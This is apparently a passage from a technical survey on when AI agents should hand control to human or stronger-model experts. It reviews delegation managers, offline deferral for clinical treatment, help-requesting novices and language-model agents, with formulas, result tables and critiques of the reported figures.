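One approach is to train a separate program, a *manager*, to choose who acts. *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) tests this in a grid world where some agents move one cell per step and others move two or three. The manager receives the state, its own choice of agent and the result, but not the agent's individual actions. Because it learns the effect of each agent's turn as a whole, the agents can have different actions. UCRL2-MC requires all agents to have the same actions because it combines their data about each action.

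That manager chose an agent at every step. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), the manager chooses only at the start and when the team breaks a constraint, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance to other cars. The chosen agent then keeps control until the next violation or the end of the drive. The manager receives no observations between these choices and has no access to the rewards that shaped the drivers' behavior.

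To describe these long turns, Fuchs and colleagues use an *absorbing Markov chain*, a random process that runs until it reaches one of a set of stopping states. Let $Q_d$ contain the probabilities of moving between ordinary states when agent $d$ drives, and let $R_d$ contain the probabilities of moving from an ordinary state to a stopping state. Then

$$B_d = (I - Q_d)^{-1} R_d$$

gives the probability that each stopping state is the next one the team reaches. Suppose there is one ordinary state, and at each step the driver has a 90% chance of staying in it, an 8% chance of getting too close to another car and a 2% chance of arriving. The inverse is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so the driver gets too close before arriving with probability $10 \times 0.08 = 0.8$. The manager never calculates these matrices. It learns which agent to choose from the jumps it observes.

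At the end of a drive, the manager receives the reward

$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{goal reached}\} - \tanh\Big(\delta \sum_v \rho_v w_v\Big),$$

where $\rho_v$ is the frequency of violations of type $v$ and $w_v$ is their weight, which is 5 for speeding, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty cannot exceed 1. The published value of $\delta$ is 300. As a multiplier, this would push the penalty almost to 1 for any realistic number of violations, and the manager could not tell a slightly careless drive from a terrible one. The experiments may have divided by 300 instead.

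The penalty is meant to keep changes of control rare, but it applies to every violation, even if the manager then leaves the same driver in control. It therefore isn't a switching cost. Two drives with the same three violations get the same penalty, whether control changed hands three times or not at all.

Waiting for a violation can also mean waiting too long. In the driving tests, a car travels at up to 9.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop from full speed. The drivers' minimum safe distance is 10 metres, and the manager's limits are similar. By the time the manager can bring in a better driver, that driver may be unable to stop. (A left turn is less of a problem, since the speed limit there is 3.5 metres per second and the stopping distance is 3.4 metres.)

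In a two-dimensional simulator, the team's car had to turn left, turn right or go straight at a junction without traffic lights. Two other cars crossed the junction and gave way only when following behind. Both drivers were programs with the same driving rules but different blind spots. In 250 test drives, Fuchs and colleagues compared the trained manager with each driver alone and with a manager that picked a driver at random after every violation.

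If one driver had no blind spot, the manager learned to rely on that driver and did about as well as that driver alone. If both had blind spots, the team generally did at least as well as the better driver, and sometimes far better. The most striking case paired a "human" who could miss cars outside the headlights at night with an AI that could miss cars of a certain colour. The managed team's success rate was over 54% higher than the better solo driver's for right turns and over 175% higher for left turns.

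In the abstract, Fuchs and colleagues instead give the best result as about 187% of the best solo agent's performance, but in their results section, 187% is the increase over the *random manager* for left turns. An increase of 175% over the better solo driver means succeeding 2.75 times as often, and a success rate can't exceed 100%, so that driver completed at most 36% of left turns. Because both drivers crashed or failed so often, there was a lot of room for improvement, and the 175% increase doesn't show how much a manager could add to a competent driver and a good autopilot.

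Fuchs and colleagues show that standard reinforcement learning converges to the best manager if the number of states is finite. They don't show how long this takes, and the result doesn't cover the driving manager, which uses neural networks and continuous states. *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) compares managers with the true optimum in small grid worlds, where entering certain cells ended the episode in failure. Most managers were at or near the optimum in both path length and number of delegations. None of these experiments included human participants.

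### Sequential deferral from past records

A manager that learns by trial and error would be hard to justify in a hospital because it would experiment on patients. The method of Joshi and colleagues instead learns from past treatment records. It assumes that a hospital has a fixed machine policy developed elsewhere and its own records of how its clinicians treated patients. At each step, the system either lets the machine choose the treatment or defers to the clinician.

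Let $V^{\text{defer}}_t(s)$ be the expected total reward if the clinician acts at step $t$, and $V^{\text{wait}}_t(s)$ the expected total reward if the machine does. In both cases, the deferral rule decides who acts afterwards. The system defers if

$$P\left(V^{\text{wait}}_t(s) < V^{\text{defer}}_t(s) - c\right) > \tau,$$

where $c$ is a charge for deferring and $\tau$ is a threshold the designer chooses. The probability is there because the records leave some doubt about how patients respond to treatment. The algorithm estimates it as follows:

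1. It uses the records to calculate a range of plausible models of the patients, with a probability for each. Every time step has its own model, because a treatment that works early on may stop working later.
2. It draws $K$ models at random from that range.
3. It starts at the last step and works backwards. For every state and every sampled model, it calculates the value of deferring now and the value of waiting, using the deferral rule it has already found for later steps.
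4. It counts the share of models in which deferring wins by more than $c$. If that share is above $\tau$, the rule for this state and step is to defer.
5. It repeats the calculation on resampled versions of the records to refine the rule.

If deferring to the human is better in 70 of 100 models, the system defers at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. A high threshold therefore leaves the machine in control when the evidence is mixed, which is cautious only if the machine is the safer choice.

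The charge $c$ applies to each deferred step, so it is a control cost, like $c_c$, and nothing penalizes handing a patient back and forth. As printed, the equations also leave $c$ out of the later values, so they do not penalize a choice for the deferrals it will lead to later.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data:

- A synthetic task has eight states and 15 steps. Every state gives a reward of 1 except one, which gives −5. The machine makes poor choices in three states that lead towards the bad one, and the better action changes twice during the episode.
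- A diabetes simulator covers 24 hours of insulin treatment in 15-minute intervals. During the day, each simulated patient gradually takes on the characteristics of another.
- The HIV data come from the records of 32,960 patients, with 25 drug combinations. In one case study, the system can defer to the second-line therapy in medical guidelines. In the other, it can defer to a therapy that clinical collaborators supplied for a different viral subtype.

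The table shows the average total reward, without the charge for deferring. "One at a time" is the better of two earlier methods that treat each decision separately.

| | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, guidelines | HIV, subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| One at a time | 6.4 | 35.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Sequential deferral | 8.0 | 36.9 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
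| Share of steps deferred | 51% | 40% | 34% | 46% |

Sequential deferral had the highest average on all four, and used the expert for about half the steps or fewer. In the guidelines case, its lead over the expert alone is small, and their error margins overlap. On the synthetic task, it deferred in the three states where the machine's actions were about to lead to trouble, although the reward there was still good. A version that used only the immediate reward deferred only after the patient had reached the bad state, and scored 5.6. On the diabetes simulator, the same version scored 36.8, close to the full method, because insulin's effects show up quickly.

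Accounting for uncertainty about the model made a large difference for the real records. Using a single sampled model instead of many lowered the HIV scores from 14.8 to 9.3 and from 8.8 to 6.5, but barely changed the other two.

Joshi and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary planning that treats deferring as an extra action, and their method performed much better. But the planner in that comparison could hand over control only once and never got it back. The backward recursion for switching allows control to pass back and forth, so the result doesn't count against it.

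The experts in the synthetic and diabetes tests were programs. The HIV experiments used real patients' data, but no decisions were deferred to a doctor, and the scores are estimates of what would have happened. The scores also omit any penalty for switching control. Joshi and colleagues report how many steps the expert controlled but not how many handovers occurred, so a reader can't add that penalty afterwards.

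### Asking for control in unfamiliar situations

Past records help only if future situations resemble them. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) studies a machine, called the *novice*, that has mastered its training tasks and then faces harder ones. An expert is available for the new tasks but not during training. At each step the novice decides whether it or the expert acts, so it can take control back after handing it over.

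Each step of expert control reduces the total reward by $\alpha\bar{R}$, where $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns a reward of 10 over 50 steps, $\bar{R}$ is 0.2, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ each step of expert control subtracts 0.1. At $\alpha = 1$, leaving every step to the expert gives a total reward of about zero. A method's score combines its results over the whole range of $\alpha$ because users will disagree about what an expert's time is worth.

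With no expert to practise with, the novice needs another way to choose its rule for when to ask for help. Danesh and colleagues simulate the test using the training tasks. They train a deliberately weak novice, have the real novice act as its expert, and pick the rule that works best for this pair. The real novice then uses that rule with the real expert.

One study compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. Some methods never asked for help, always asked, or asked at random. Others asked when the novice's action probabilities showed little confidence, or when a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar. No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several.

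The rules for asking were mostly too simple. When Danesh and colleagues replaced them with rules trained directly on the test tasks, with the expert present, performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. Better ways of choosing between the existing rules usually helped very little.

The success of random requests may depend on the benchmark's lack of a switching cost. A novice that asks with probability 0.5 at each step changes who is in control at half the steps, on average, so with even a modest switching cost, random requests would probably fall well behind. The experts were also programs, which responded instantly however often control changed. Unlike the mentor model for irreversible mistakes, the benchmark comes with no guarantee about what happens when the novice fails to ask.

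### Language-model agents that hand over single steps

In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that search a simulated house for objects and carry out ambiguous instructions. At each step, the agent decides whether to request help from a stronger model.

An obvious rule, asking for help whenever the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, did worse than asking at random in the harder tasks. Help raised the chance of success slightly, the weaker model took over again, and the chance soon fell back below the threshold, so control kept switching without the agent getting out of trouble. The threshold identified difficult states but didn't account for what would happen after the help ended.

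Min and colleagues therefore use planning. Success earns a reward of 1 and each request subtracts $r$, so the value of a state is $S - rM$, where $S$ is the chance of success and $M$ is the expected number of requests. If asking now raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% and the expected number of requests from 1 to 1.5, it is worthwhile when $r$ is below $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. (The formula in the paper also multiplies each number of requests by a chance of success, which doesn't follow from this definition.) A designer who knows how many requests per task are acceptable doesn't have to guess $r$. The algorithm tries different values until the plan meets that limit, which takes minutes and needs no new data.

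On 40 harder test tasks, the weaker model succeeded in 12 alone and in 27 with help at every step, which took an average of 7.8 requests. Planned requests led to 25 successes with an average of 1.0 request. Random requests led to 19 with slightly more help, and the threshold rule led to 17 with the same amount.

The planner works from a table of observed states, so the counting problem comes up again. Min and colleagues train a language model on the table's recommendations to cover states that are missing from it. The success rate was 49% on training tasks where the plan ran into a missing state and 63% on the other training tasks. When they trained the model only on states along the planned route, success on the tasks with missing states fell to 29%, and the agent made 3.4 requests per task instead of the expected 0.45.

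Two methods need no model of what happens next. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) let a small model propose each action and pass the step to a large one if the small model gave its own words a low probability. They set the probability threshold on 100 practice episodes so that the large model would act about five times per episode. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) trains a separate program to predict whether an action will fail. The prediction is based on the model's confidence, whether repeated attempts agree, whether the command is valid and how much damage a mistake could do. The stronger model handles 30% of the steps.

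The next table compares success rates. The household search task comes from Min and colleagues, the text-based chores and the grid puzzle come from *ReDAct*, and the office tasks, which involve calendars, email and files, come from Younesi.

| Task | Weaker model alone | Random requests | Selective requests | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household search | 30% | 48% | 63% | 68% |
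| Text-based chores | 68% | 77% | 81% | 78% |
| Grid puzzle | 86% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Office tasks | 48% | 60% | 69% | 82% |

Requesting help at random closes between a third and nearly nine tenths of the gap between the two models. Choosing when to request it does better in every row, but the evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence that help is useful. In the office tasks, the advantage over random requests is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 18.8. Choosing a model once per task, instead of at each step, succeeded in 57% of the office tasks with the same share of steps going to the stronger model.

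Neither of the 2026 methods includes a handover cost, although handovers between programs aren't free. In *ReDAct*, the large model has to read the history of the task and reason from scratch, so a late request costs more than an early one. For the 400 text-based chores, the small model alone cost about $9, the large model alone $45 and the combination $16. Making the requests at random cost less, $14, because they came earlier on average.

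In all these tests, the "expert" was a stronger program or a search procedure. A few other studies use real people. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software, lets an agent specify a step it needs help with. A human expert carries out that step, and the agent then continues. In another mode, the expert watches and takes over when the agent makes a serious error or is about to do something irreversible.

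In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) train an agent in Minecraft to consult a human expert. They report that success rates rose by 32% on normal tasks and by nearly 70% on very difficult ones, with little human help. The agent uses the expert's reasoning in its own plan, so this is closer to taking advice than to switching control.

The number of requests is a poor measure of effort for human takeovers. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* counts each unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, however many steps it lasts, and measures how often the agent gets control back afterwards. A designer would need data in this form to estimate a switching cost for web agents.

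People often supervise a robot while it learns a physical task and take over when it gets stuck. Programs are beginning to handle some of these takeovers. *UniIntervene* (2026) presents a program that detects when the robot has stopped making progress and steers it towards situations that worked out well after earlier interventions. In tests on real robots, it raised success rates and substantially reduced the number of human interventions. Slow, unproductive exploration was a bigger problem than catastrophic failure. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also learns when to return control to the robot, and a human can still take over if both programs fail.
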